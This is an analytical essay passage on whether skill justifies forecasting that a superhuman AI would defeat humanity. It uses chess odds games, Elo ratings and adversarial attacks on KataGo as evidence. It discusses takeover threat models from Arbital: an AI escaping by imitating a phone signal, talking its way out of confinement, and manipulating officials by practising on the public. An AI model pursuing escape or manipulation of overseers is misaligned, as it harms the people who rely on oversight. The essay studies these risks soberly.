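| What you are asked to predict | Informed agent | Random agent |
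|---|---|---|
| It opens door A in the first round | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It opens A, C, C, B, A over the five rounds | 1/243 | 1/243 |
| It opens door A in the first round and A wins | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| It opens door A in the first round and A loses | 0 | 2/9 |
| It wins the first round | 1 | 1/3 |
| It wins all five rounds | 1 | 1/243 |

Your forecasts of which doors the agents will open are identical, even for the whole sequence of five. But the informed agent's choice depends on where the winning door is, which you don't know, and the random agent's choice doesn't. Probabilities for the choices alone leave out that dependence. Someone who saw only which doors opened, and never learned who won, couldn't tell which agent she was watching, however long she watched.

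Chess hides no information from the player. The best move follows from the position and the rules, so a player with unlimited time to think could work it out. Arbital therefore attributes the difference to your lack of "logical omniscience", meaning that you don't know everything that follows from what you know. The effect is the same as in the door game, because Deep Blue's moves, unlike RandomBlue's, depend on consequences you haven't worked out.

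For this reason, a surprising move should raise your estimate of Deep Blue's chances but lower your estimate of RandomBlue's. Suppose you think that Deep Blue's best move, an exchange of rooks, would give it a 70 per cent chance of winning, and that giving up a bishop would leave it with 40 per cent. If Deep Blue gives up the bishop, you should usually think that its chances are better than 70 per cent. The exchange may have had a flaw you missed, but Deep Blue also preferred the sacrifice to every other move on the board, so the sacrifice is probably much stronger than it looked. If RandomBlue gives up the bishop, it has randomly picked a move that you had good reason to think was bad, and you should lower your estimate to 40 per cent.

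How much a queen sacrifice should change your forecast also depends on what else the player could have done. A strong player who gives up a queen with several comfortable moves available has probably seen a win, whereas one who was already losing may be desperate. Similarly, whether odd behaviour from an AI system should alarm anyone depends on how capable they already have reason to think the system is.

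### What aiming adds

One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected to the example of the drive to the airport, asking "Is gravity really such a genius?" The commenter's point was that you can't calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but you know that it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

Another commenter identified the difference. If you know the odds of every bounce in the machine, you can calculate where the ball is likely to finish. But as RandomBlue demonstrates, the odds you would give each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict who will win. You also have to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

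An older and more practical way to tell the cases apart is to add an obstacle. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces the passage in *Principles of Psychology* where William James describes iron filings flying to a magnet. If a card covers the poles, the filings press against it forever and never go round it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet if he can, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water will lodge under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same place would swim down and find its way round the rim. A pinball behaves like the bubbles, because it comes to rest against whatever blocks the hole.

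A third commenter observed that aiming in this sense takes very little intelligence. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter found nothing mysterious in any of Yudkowsky's cases, since the system picks whatever action produces the result.

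That seems right, and the thermostat also shows where such forecasts fail. A boiler that holds a room at 20 degrees on an ordinary winter night won't do it in a blizzard with the windows open. Any system that aims at a result can cope with some range of obstacles, and a forecast of the result is reliable only within that range. For a thermostat the range depends on the boiler's power, which anyone can look up, and for Kasparov we have the record of his games. Nobody has comparable evidence for an AI whose obstacle is the rest of the world, so a forecaster has to estimate the range from something else.

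### What the forecaster has to know

Inferring victory from skill is therefore justified only if we know the agent's goal, we have evidence that it is skilled at this particular contest, and skill improves the chance of winning that contest.

The goal is the easiest part to supply. A friend driving you to the airport who secretly wanted you to miss your flight might make the same turns for the first mile as a loyal one, so early actions may not reveal a goal. But a forecast of what an AI would do if it tried to gain the upper hand already assumes the goal. The forecaster still has to say what the AI is trying to get, because an AI might be skilled enough to stay switched on for a year but not to control every government.

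Evidence of skill usually comes from past results. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that an agent in the door game can see the winning door, and that otherwise it is guessing. Each win is three times as likely from an informed agent as from a random one, so five wins in a row multiply the odds by 243 and raise your estimate to about 71 per cent, and a sixth win raises it to 88 per cent. But an agent can also have partial skill. If it sees the winning door half the time and guesses the rest of the time, it wins two rounds in three, which is twice as good as chance, but it wins five in a row only 13 per cent of the time. So good evidence that an agent beats chance, or beats people, may be poor evidence that it would get through a long series of steps without a failure.

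Such a forecast is justified only if skill helps in the contest, which is easy to overlook because the examples meet this condition so well. If the door game is changed so that each round has a one in ten chance that no door wins, the informed agent is just as skilled but wins all five rounds only 59 per cent of the time. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" only if more thinking keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich. A problem is also not rich if it has one good solution among a great many failures that give no hint of where it is. For example, a genius would be no better than anyone else at guessing a long random password.

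Defenders of the AI forecast can fairly reply that few problems in the real world are as closed as a puzzle. Arbital remarks that a noughts-and-crosses program that got onto the internet could pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, and a genius who needs a password can try talking to the person who knows it. A clever agent can sometimes replace a contest where skill doesn't help with one where it does. Whether it can depends on the facts of the case, such as how many people know the password and what they would do if asked for it.

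### Whether skill carries over

No AI has seized control of a country, so the evidence of skill must come from other tasks. Arbital accepts that skill at one task often doesn't transfer to others. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but no beaver could study a hive and use the honeycomb pattern to strengthen its dam. Programs that play only chess or Go have the same limitation.

According to Arbital, an AI's record in one field would transfer to others if the AI could work backwards from a goal through steps that belong to different fields. Its example is an AI that escapes from a computer by using the machine's memory to imitate a mobile phone signal. To think of that plan, the AI must know something about memory chips, phones and the internet, and also that people will try to stop it. A single language model now writes software, solves olympiad problems and holds a conversation about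 either, which is already a much broader range of skills than a beaver's ability to build dams. So the objection that an AI's skill stays inside one narrow field is much weaker than it was when the best-known examples were game-playing programs.

It hasn't gone away, though, because some of what makes an agent effective is local. Yudkowsky's friend could use his talent for planning routes in any city, but his knowledge of one city's streets wouldn't help him in another. An AI that reasons superbly about mathematics would bring that reasoning to a struggle with a government, but it wouldn't automatically know which officials trust one another or how a new material behaves in a factory. Somebody has to find these things out. The more a victory depends on such facts, the less we can learn about it from a record in mathematics or programming.

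An AI's victory is harder to forecast than a car's arrival at the airport because the AI would face opponents, and harder than a superior chess player's win because the AI would begin with far fewer resources than those opponents. Arbital compares this disadvantage to a handicap in Go, where a superhuman player might beat the best human even if the human started with a two-stone advantage. It suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might similarly talk its way out of confinement, "eat the stock market" in a month starting from $1,000, or defeat the world's combined armies given a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start.

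Go players can test the first of these claims by adding stones until the machine loses, but nobody knows how many stones an army is worth. The comparison is a good reason to believe that skill can make up for some material disadvantage, but it doesn't justify changing "might" and "could" in Arbital's sentence to "would".

### Whether there is a way to find

A forecast of a result can be sound even if the forecaster can't say how the result will come about. In the door game, you know equally little about the doors in both versions, yet you are certain that one agent will win all five rounds and nearly certain that the other won't. So the many critics who hear "It will find a way" as an admission that the speaker doesn't know what would happen are judging too quickly.

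But the phrase combines two claims, that a way exists and that the agent would find it and carry it out. The rules of the door game guarantee a winning door, and the passenger knows that roads lead to the airport. Nothing guarantees that an AI with a given amount of money and hardware has any course of action that ends in control of the world, however well it chooses. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that such a course exists, and a 95 per cent chance that a superintelligence would find it and carry it out if it does. She should put the chance of victory at 57 per cent, and even for a cleverer AI she should not go above 60 per cent.

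Arbital argues that people today may be unable to recognise a superintelligence's plan as one that would work. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces. He wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because he lacked the facts that explain why it works. So if critics can't think of a way for the AI to win, or find the suggested ways silly, that is weak evidence against the forecast.

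The air conditioner example is persuasive up to a point, but it comes from people who know that air conditioners work. An eleventh-century scholar might have been just as confident that a wise enough alchemist could brew an elixir of immortality, and his ignorance of chemistry would not have helped him tell which of the two was possible. Arbital concludes, more cautiously, that when humans don't know all the rules of a field, they "cannot readily put low upper bounds" on how well an AI might do there. That is a reason to reject confident forecasts that humanity would hold out, but it doesn't justify confident forecasts that humanity would lose, because people who can't set an upper limit still don't know how well the AI would do.

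Confidence that a superhuman AI has some way to win would have to come from evidence that it has many. If ten possible routes each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being workable, the chance that at least one was workable would be 89 per cent. If all ten depended on the same thing, such as building a factory without anyone noticing, that chance could fall as low as 20 per cent. People who are certain that a superintelligence would win tend to picture something like the first case, while their critics suspect that the routes share a bottleneck.

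### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, made an argument in 1957 that closely resembles Vinge's principle. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes it from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* and uses it against forecasts of superintelligence. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and scientific methods can't predict that growth. In his words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it, just as anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move would already have found it. Popper also worked out a formal proof, crediting a conversation with or letter from Alan Turing in about 1950. According to *Can we predict the future course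 of history?*, it shows that no predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results".

Popper's argument is a serious objection to forecasts that name the weapon a superintelligence would invent, but it is much less damaging to forecasts of who would win. Popper himself said that his argument left room for predictions that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions", and "a superhuman AI would win if it tried" is a prediction of that type. He did rule out predicting historical developments so far as they depend on new knowledge, and an AI that won by inventing things would depend on new knowledge. But we can forecast that Kasparov will beat Mr. G, even though his victory may depend on ideas that nobody has had before the game begins. New ideas prevent a forecast of the result only when the result depends on which ideas come up. A conflict with an AI could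 be like that, for instance if the outcome depended on whether a new weapon or the defence against it was easier to discover.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* criticizes the argument itself. If future knowledge is defined as what people don't know yet, then nobody knows it now. A professor could use the same reasoning to tell his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions he doesn't know the answers to. That reason is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article also mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century expected television without having any idea how to build a set.

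The longtermism essay usefully explains why some long forecasts succeed. Astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the laws of gravitation hold everywhere and always. Trends do not last in the same way, so a child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Part of the case that a superhuman AI would win rests only on the pattern that smarter agents have tended to beat less smart ones, and a forecaster who relies on that pattern should explain why it would hold this far out. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence goes beyond human understanding, on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he called prophecy.

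In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a science could do respectable work with forecasts that leave out the particulars, which he called "pattern predictions". An economist can state the general conditions under which prices will balance supply and demand, but can't predict the prices themselves, because they depend on facts scattered among more people than anyone could question. Hayek insisted that such a theory could still turn out false. He said his own would fail if a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, didn't lead to unemployment.

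He also gave an example of where forecasting from skill fails. In a ball game between a few people of "approximately equal skill", knowing how good they are in general isn't enough to predict the winner. You would also need particular facts, such as how closely each player is paying attention. A forecaster can ignore those facts only when one side's advantage is large enough to outweigh them, and how large it must be varies enormously from one game to another.

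## Measure how far skill decides the contest

Chess is one of the few contests in which anyone can look up how large an advantage has to be before a forecaster can ignore everything else. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that players use, and explained it in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). Every player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the score per game that the stronger one should expect:

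E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a gap of 400 gives 0.91 and a gap of 800 gives 0.99.

An expected score forecasts the outcome of a game without predicting any particular move, and every game tests the forecast. When a game ends, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the result and the expected score. If one game can move a rating by at most ten points, a player with an expected score of 0.76 gains 2.4 points for winning and loses 7.6 for losing. A rating that is too high will therefore fall until the forecasts are accurate.

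The world championship match that began in Geneva on 24 November 2026 is a current example. The challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, was rated 2782 and the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, 2710, according to Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке*. The 72-point gap gives Sindarov an expected score of 0.60 per game, or 4.2 points from seven games. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) reported that he had two wins and five draws after seven games, which makes 4.5 points. Seven games are far too few to confirm the formula, since one more draw in place of a win would have left him with 4. But many more games are on record, and *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* checks the formula against two databases of them, one of games between people and one of games between computers.

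Ratings also forecast games between players who have never met. If Ann is rated 200 points above Bob and Bob 200 above Carol, the higher-rated player in each pair has odds of about 3.2 to 1, and multiplying them gives Ann odds of 10 to 1 against Carol. This works because the rules never change and all three players belong to one pool, linked by scored games. Nobody has such a record for an AI against humanity, and no chain of intermediate opponents connects a language model's scores in mathematics or programming to its chances against a government.

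Even in games with excellent records, several things can break the link between skill and winning, and there at least people can measure them.

### Ceilings

A game has a skill ceiling if, beyond some level, more ability stops improving the result. In noughts and crosses the ceiling is so low that people already reach it. Draughts has a ceiling too, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, as a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007. But a ceiling only stops a stronger player from winning if the opponent is close to it. Hardly any human plays draughts perfectly, so a perfect program still beats people.

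In chess, the ceiling seems to be not far above the best engines but far above the best people. Nobody has solved the game, but the great majority of games between engines, and of correspondence games in which both players may use engines, end in draws, as Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) explains. Draws between engines could mean that both sides play almost perfectly or only that neither can find the other's mistakes. The blogger apriiori, in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, guesses that modern engines are still nowhere near good enough to be unbeatable. Either way, humans are far behind. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* rates the strongest engines above 3,600 and the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, at 2,833. With that gap, the Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of about 0.99.

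Physics limits how well some practical tasks can be done. A wind turbine can never capture more than about 59 per cent of the energy in the wind that passes through it, and good turbines already capture over 40 per cent. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, argues that the physics of producing energy is so constrained and well understood that any energy technology a superintelligence built would probably be one humans had at least considered. The argument is plausible for power stations but much less so for writing software or planning a campaign, where nobody has calculated the best possible performance. A forecaster therefore has to consider the limit separately for each skill the AI would need.

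### Handicaps

A strong chess player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a pawn, a knight or even the queen. Engines now do this against grandmasters, and the results are the best available measure of how much skill it takes to make up for missing resources.

For a long time the results favoured people. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes beating Stockfish, one of the two strongest engines, when it played without its queen. titotal avoided risky play and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), the human started with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would leave 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and a simpler board with fewer traps. titotal used this result to argue against people who think a superintelligence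 could obviously overcome any shortage of resources, since by the same reasoning Stockfish should obviously have won.

However, the engine had not been prepared for playing without a queen. Volunteers on the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, whose engine is about as strong as Stockfish at ordinary chess, later trained neural networks for games that start a piece down. Before that, the engine Komodo Dragon had the best result in official knight-odds matches at rapid speed, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses against grandmasters (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*). Leela's ordinary network, also playing without a knight, lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. A specialised network then beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5.

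The odds networks avoid exchanges, the opposite of titotal's advice. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots on his home computers, explained in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. By January 2025, the version that plays without a queen had won 338 games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against very strong online players who had one minute each for the whole game. So two engines of about equal strength at ordinary chess performed very differently without a queen, and no one could have predicted this from their ordinary ratings.

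#### How much a piece is worth

The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games that Leela played without a rook on 29 November 2025 against players at a Jerusalem chess club, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 0.71, which corresponds to a gap of 155 points. The humans' average rating was 2166, so Leela without a rook played like someone rated about 2321. Against titled players it did better, playing at a rating of 2417.

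Similar calculations from other matches give the rating at which a human should break even. Subtracting that rating from the engine's normal 3,600 gives a rough price for each handicap:

| Engine plays without | Time for the human | Human who would break even | Rating the engine gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes | about 2600 | about 1,000 |
| A rook | 90 minutes | about 2400 | about 1,200 |
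| A rook | 3 minutes | about 2900 | about 700 |
| Its queen, against an opponent without a knight | 3 minutes | about 2600 | about 1,000 |
| Its queen | various | 2000 to 2700 | 900 to 1,600 |

The queen row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), and the engine has improved since. The last column could be wrong by hundreds of points, because engines' 3,600 ratings come almost entirely from games against other engines, and the odds bots move within a second or two on a single graphics card. Differences between the rows are more reliable, because an error in the 3,600 affects every row equally.

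Time makes the largest difference. In the two rook rows, having 90 minutes instead of three is worth some 500 to 600 rating points to a human. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a forum thread that followed events as they happened, records the same effect within a single week of January 2025. Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2473, had an hour for each game and beat a knightless Leela with two wins, one loss and five draws. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, had three minutes and lost 8.5–0.5.

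The number of rating points a player loses by missing a given piece also depends on the player's strength. Hintze found this in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* by setting Stockfish against itself at 20 levels of strength and with 21 combinations of missing pieces. According to Pacey (2018), commenting on a site about chess variants, Kaufman once estimated that removing a knight evens out a 600-point gap between humans, whereas an engine seems to lose 1,000 points. That estimate is second-hand, but it fits Hintze's result. Together they suggest that the exchange rate between skill and resources isn't fixed, even within one game.

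#### What the handicap games imply

A side that is far ahead in resources can still lose if it can't keep making good decisions. In Jerusalem no human won a game with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as the chess site Lichess measures it, and some lost with 90 to 92. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 games while Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, by 20–14. He had a losing record on his first day, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

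People also found it much easier to draw than to win. The world-class grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played 14 blitz games against Leela playing without a rook, winning two and drawing five. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a forum member with a modest online rating, then played 14 games and won none but also drew five. In some of those draws, he locked the pawns together and shuffled his king between two squares until the position repeated. An expected score doesn't show this difference, because ten draws count the same as five wins and five losses. In a struggle for control, a draw presumably leaves people in charge, so a forecaster needs to estimate the AI's chance of winning outright.

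These games give the AI forecast limited support. They show that a large enough advantage in skill can overcome a shortage of material that experts recently thought decisive. But Leela needed networks trained to play with pieces missing, and by December 2025 the odds bots had played over a million games against people while their developers adjusted them. An AI could rehearse a takeover only in simulation. A chess program can simulate the game exactly because it has all the rules, but a simulated government would be only as accurate as the AI's knowledge of the real one.

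### Weak spots

A rating averages over the opponents a player usually meets, so it can hide a weakness that those opponents never find. The clearest case is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed KataGo any position and see its response, but could not see its internal workings. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

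An early version of the adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones that it failed to defend in time. With less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won over 97 per cent of games against a version that plays better than any human. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

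The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so it should be rated below them. But its 97 per cent score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, which is itself above the professionals. No set of ratings can describe both results. Multiplying odds along a chain of opponents, as the ratings do for Ann, Bob and Carol, gives the wrong answer here.

#### Attempts to repair them

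Go programs should be unusually easy to repair, because the attack is simple enough to explain to a novice and every game has a clear winner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training, after which the original adversary never won. The researchers then retrained the adversary, and the new version won 56 per cent of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move.

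They then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final attacker still won 42 per cent of games at the same search depth. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either. A program built on a different design lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained ring attack. *ResTNet* (2024), which mixes the two designs, reports a sharp drop in the attack's success rate from an average of 70 per cent, but Tseng and colleagues describe a network of this mixed type as still vulnerable.

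The defences did make attacks harder. One fresh adversary trained against the nine-round defender won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Any fixed attack was also fairly easy to block, but blocking one variation on the ring left the program open to the next, even though a human would have handled both in the same way.

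This gives some comfort to anyone who expects people to resist an AI, because very high average ability didn't prevent blunders that an amateur would avoid. But the attacker could practise against an unchanging copy of its victim for as long as it liked. An AI company could do the same with its own model, since it holds a copy, but the public couldn't if the model changed its methods after each failure. Practice can also work without special equipment. The player who wrote *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* kept trying until he found a 250-year-old opening line that beat the odds bot. People could only persist like that against an AI if they survived their earlier defeats.

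People have weak spots too, and an AI might find them. Practising would be harder than against a Go program, because a cabinet minister can't be copied and questioned ten thousand times. The AI could practise on the general public and hope that what works there also works on ministers. Wang and colleagues' attack carried over to other Go programs, so a weakness found in one target may exist in others that learned in a similar way.

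### Limits on information

Some events are unpredictable for any mind, however clever, because tiny errors grow too fast. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, worked through an example with a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces between three round posts, each 2 centimetres in radius, set at least 5 centimetres apart, and the player tries to keep it there as long as possible.

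Suppose the player's aim is off by a small distance e. Because the post is round, the ball strikes a slightly different part of its surface, where the slope is different by an angle of at least e/R, with R the radius of the post. A bounce doubles that angle. The ball then travels a distance of at least L to the next post, so it arrives off target by at least

e × 2L/R

If L is 5 centimetres and R is 2, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An initial error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a post, so nobody can tell by then whether the ball will hit the post. Since no machine can place a ball more precisely than to within an atom's width, not even a superintelligence could plan a longer sequence of bounces.

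Large improvements in aim let a player plan relatively few extra bounces. By the same rule, a player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can plan about three bounces, and making the aim a million times more precise adds fewer than nine more. A superintelligence would be far better than a person at this game, but it would not be omniscient, and the number of bounces it could plan has a low limit that we can calculate.

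People don't always know where such a limit lies, however, and they may be further from it than they think. The atmosphere is chaotic too, and after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the place's past climate. But forecasts for the next few days have kept improving, and AI models have recently improved hurricane forecasts. Better models can bring forecasters closer to the limit without removing it.

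#### Planning around the unpredictable

A planner can often choose actions that will succeed however the unpredictable part turns out. AI Impacts points out that good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that brings it back, instead of calculating long chains of bounces. Similarly, a homeowner who doesn't know which year a hurricane will come can fit storm shutters now.

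*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) concludes that limits on prediction are real but in practice hardly restrict what an AI could do. It cites a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead, so people facing the same uncertainty differed a lot in how well they could predict. It also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who listed poker and warfare among the highly uncertain fields that still reward skill, because the best moves reliably raise the chance of success.

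This reply refutes the simple argument that intelligence is useless in an unpredictable world, but it doesn't show that every goal has a plan that avoids the unpredictable parts. A pinball player can keep returning the ball to the flipper because the machine has ramps that lead there and nobody is trying to block them. In a conflict, the opponent can block the predictable routes, and any plan that depends on constant correction fails if the planner loses contact with what it is trying to steer.

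It also matters who finds a situation unpredictable. Leela won many of its odds games by keeping positions too complicated for its human opponents but not for itself, while the humans who beat it in Jerusalem simplified the position. Complexity that only one side can follow therefore favours the more skilful side. If neither side can follow it, as with the thirteenth bounce, skill counts for less, and a forecaster should move the odds closer to even.

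### Questions to ask of any contest

Evidence from games can't give the probability that an AI would defeat humanity, but it does show which facts a forecaster would need. The table lists them as questions about the small password trial described earlier, in which an AI has three months to talk a company's staff into giving up a password. Each answer can change the forecast even if the AI's skill stays the same. For a struggle over control of a country, most of the answers are still unknown, and a forecaster who is very confident of the result should be able to explain why those unknowns don't matter.

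| Question | In the password trial |
|---|---|
| How close is the weaker side to the skill ceiling? | If each employee knows only half the password, even a perfect persuader can't get it from one of them |
| What handicap does the stronger side have, and has it practised with it? | The AI can only talk. It may have rehearsed on people in similar jobs, or on nobody |
| Who has been able to search for weak spots? | The company can test a copy of the AI for months. The AI can't repeat its first call to the same employee |
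| Which facts does the plan depend on, and can anyone know them? | A plan that needs one tired employee on duty can fail by chance. A plan that works on anybody can't fail in that way |
| How long does each side have to think? | An employee who must answer during the call is playing blitz. One who can ask a colleague and ring back tomorrow has a much better chance |

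## Choose comparison cases outside games

To forecast how a struggle for a country would go, a forecaster can look at past struggles in war, conquest and business, but she has to decide which ones to include. The set of past cases she compares with the new one is called a reference class. Any new case belongs to many reference classes, and each gives a different probability. This is the reference-class problem. For example, a forty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons could be compared with smokers or with marathon runners, and the two groups have very different chances of living to eighty.

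The claim that the stronger side wins has the same problem. A top chess engine has an expected score of about 0.99 against the best human. In wars between very unequal opponents, the stronger side won 88 per cent of the time in the first half of the nineteenth century but only 49 per cent in the second half of the twentieth. Hardly any companies, even those far ahead of their rivals, have gone on to rule a country, although the English East India Company did.

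A forecaster who can't choose between classes can average their win rates. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a conflict with an AI would go like a chess match and a 20 per cent chance that it would go like a late twentieth-century war, with the AI as the stronger side. Her forecast that the AI would win is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 49, or 89 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, she would have to be practically certain that chess is the right comparison.

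### Hanson's demand

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this problem in a series of blog posts in late 2008. They debated whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it went from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

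Hanson looked for the past event closest to what Yudkowsky feared and chose the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky was flabbergasted that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI.

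Hanson wanted forecasters to rely on "abstractions", general claims that pick out a few features of a case and ignore the rest, rather than on a single resemblance. The right features depend on the question. A hammer's mass and volume matter to someone packing it in a tool kit, but its length and conductivity matter to someone holding it up in a thunderstorm. In a post called "Test Near, Apply Far" he added that people should test a general claim on familiar cases before they apply it to remote ones, because he thought it far too easy to invent theories about things nobody can check. An astronomer who explains the voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter, for example, should first look for that matter nearby. He has repeated the demand since, and in *Vet Abstractions*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

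Yudkowsky asked which tested claims would have let anybody predict human intelligence before it appeared. Hanson accepted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do it. Yudkowsky argued at greater length that passing a test on past cases proves less than it seems to, because several general claims can fit the same past but imply different futures. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The record fits both the claim that chips improve at a fixed rate over time and the claim that they improve with the amount of thinking engineers put in. The two claims give the same predictions as long as the engineers are human, but different ones once the engineers are AIs running on the latest chips.

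Yudkowsky also asked Hanson to meet Hanson's own standard. Hanson had used standard parts of economic growth theory to model an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that the machines in the model became cheaper over time but never thought faster than people. Hanson replied that he had used one of the simplest standard models, and he maintained that the convenience of having a claim was no reason to trust an untested one.

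Hanson's demand is easier to meet for the question of who would win than for the one they were debating, because there are records of hundreds of contests between unequal sides. But Yudkowsky's objection now counts against his own forecast. Past victories fit the claim that the more intelligent side wins, but they also fit the claims that better weapons, more allies or resistance to a disease decide the outcome. Everyone who fought in those wars had a human brain, so we can't learn from them what a very large difference in intelligence would do.

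A sensible compromise is to choose cases by the factors that determine whether a lead becomes dominance. Hanson listed some of these, including whether early wins make later wins easier and how readily rivals can copy the leader. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every competing form. The first farmers and factory owners soon had imitators. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked, and he expected it to leak in future too. Yudkowsky replied that AIs couldn't share improvements in their own thinking with biological humans, whose neurons nobody can reprogram. People might still copy an AI's inventions, or use another AI that had made the same improvements, so the comparison with industry depends partly on whether humanity has AIs on its side.

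### Three conquests

The European conquests of the early sixteenth century are the best-known cases of small forces overcoming large societies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses three of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded AI Futures, warned that he wasn't a historian and that the cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI. After reading some histories, he gave a talk on the subject, published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and reported that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

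| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, 1521 | The Inca emperor at Cajamarca, 1532 | The port of Malacca, 1511 |
| Own force | About 1,000 Spaniards | 168 Spaniards | About 1,200 men |
| Technology | 16 cannon, 13 boats, steel and horses | Steel, horses and a few guns | Some 18 ships armed with cannon |
| Opponents | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats | An army of perhaps 80,000 nearby | A garrison many times larger |
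| Allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Few at first, many later | Some merchants living in the city |
| Disease | Smallpox, from 1520 | An epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor | No advantage to either side |

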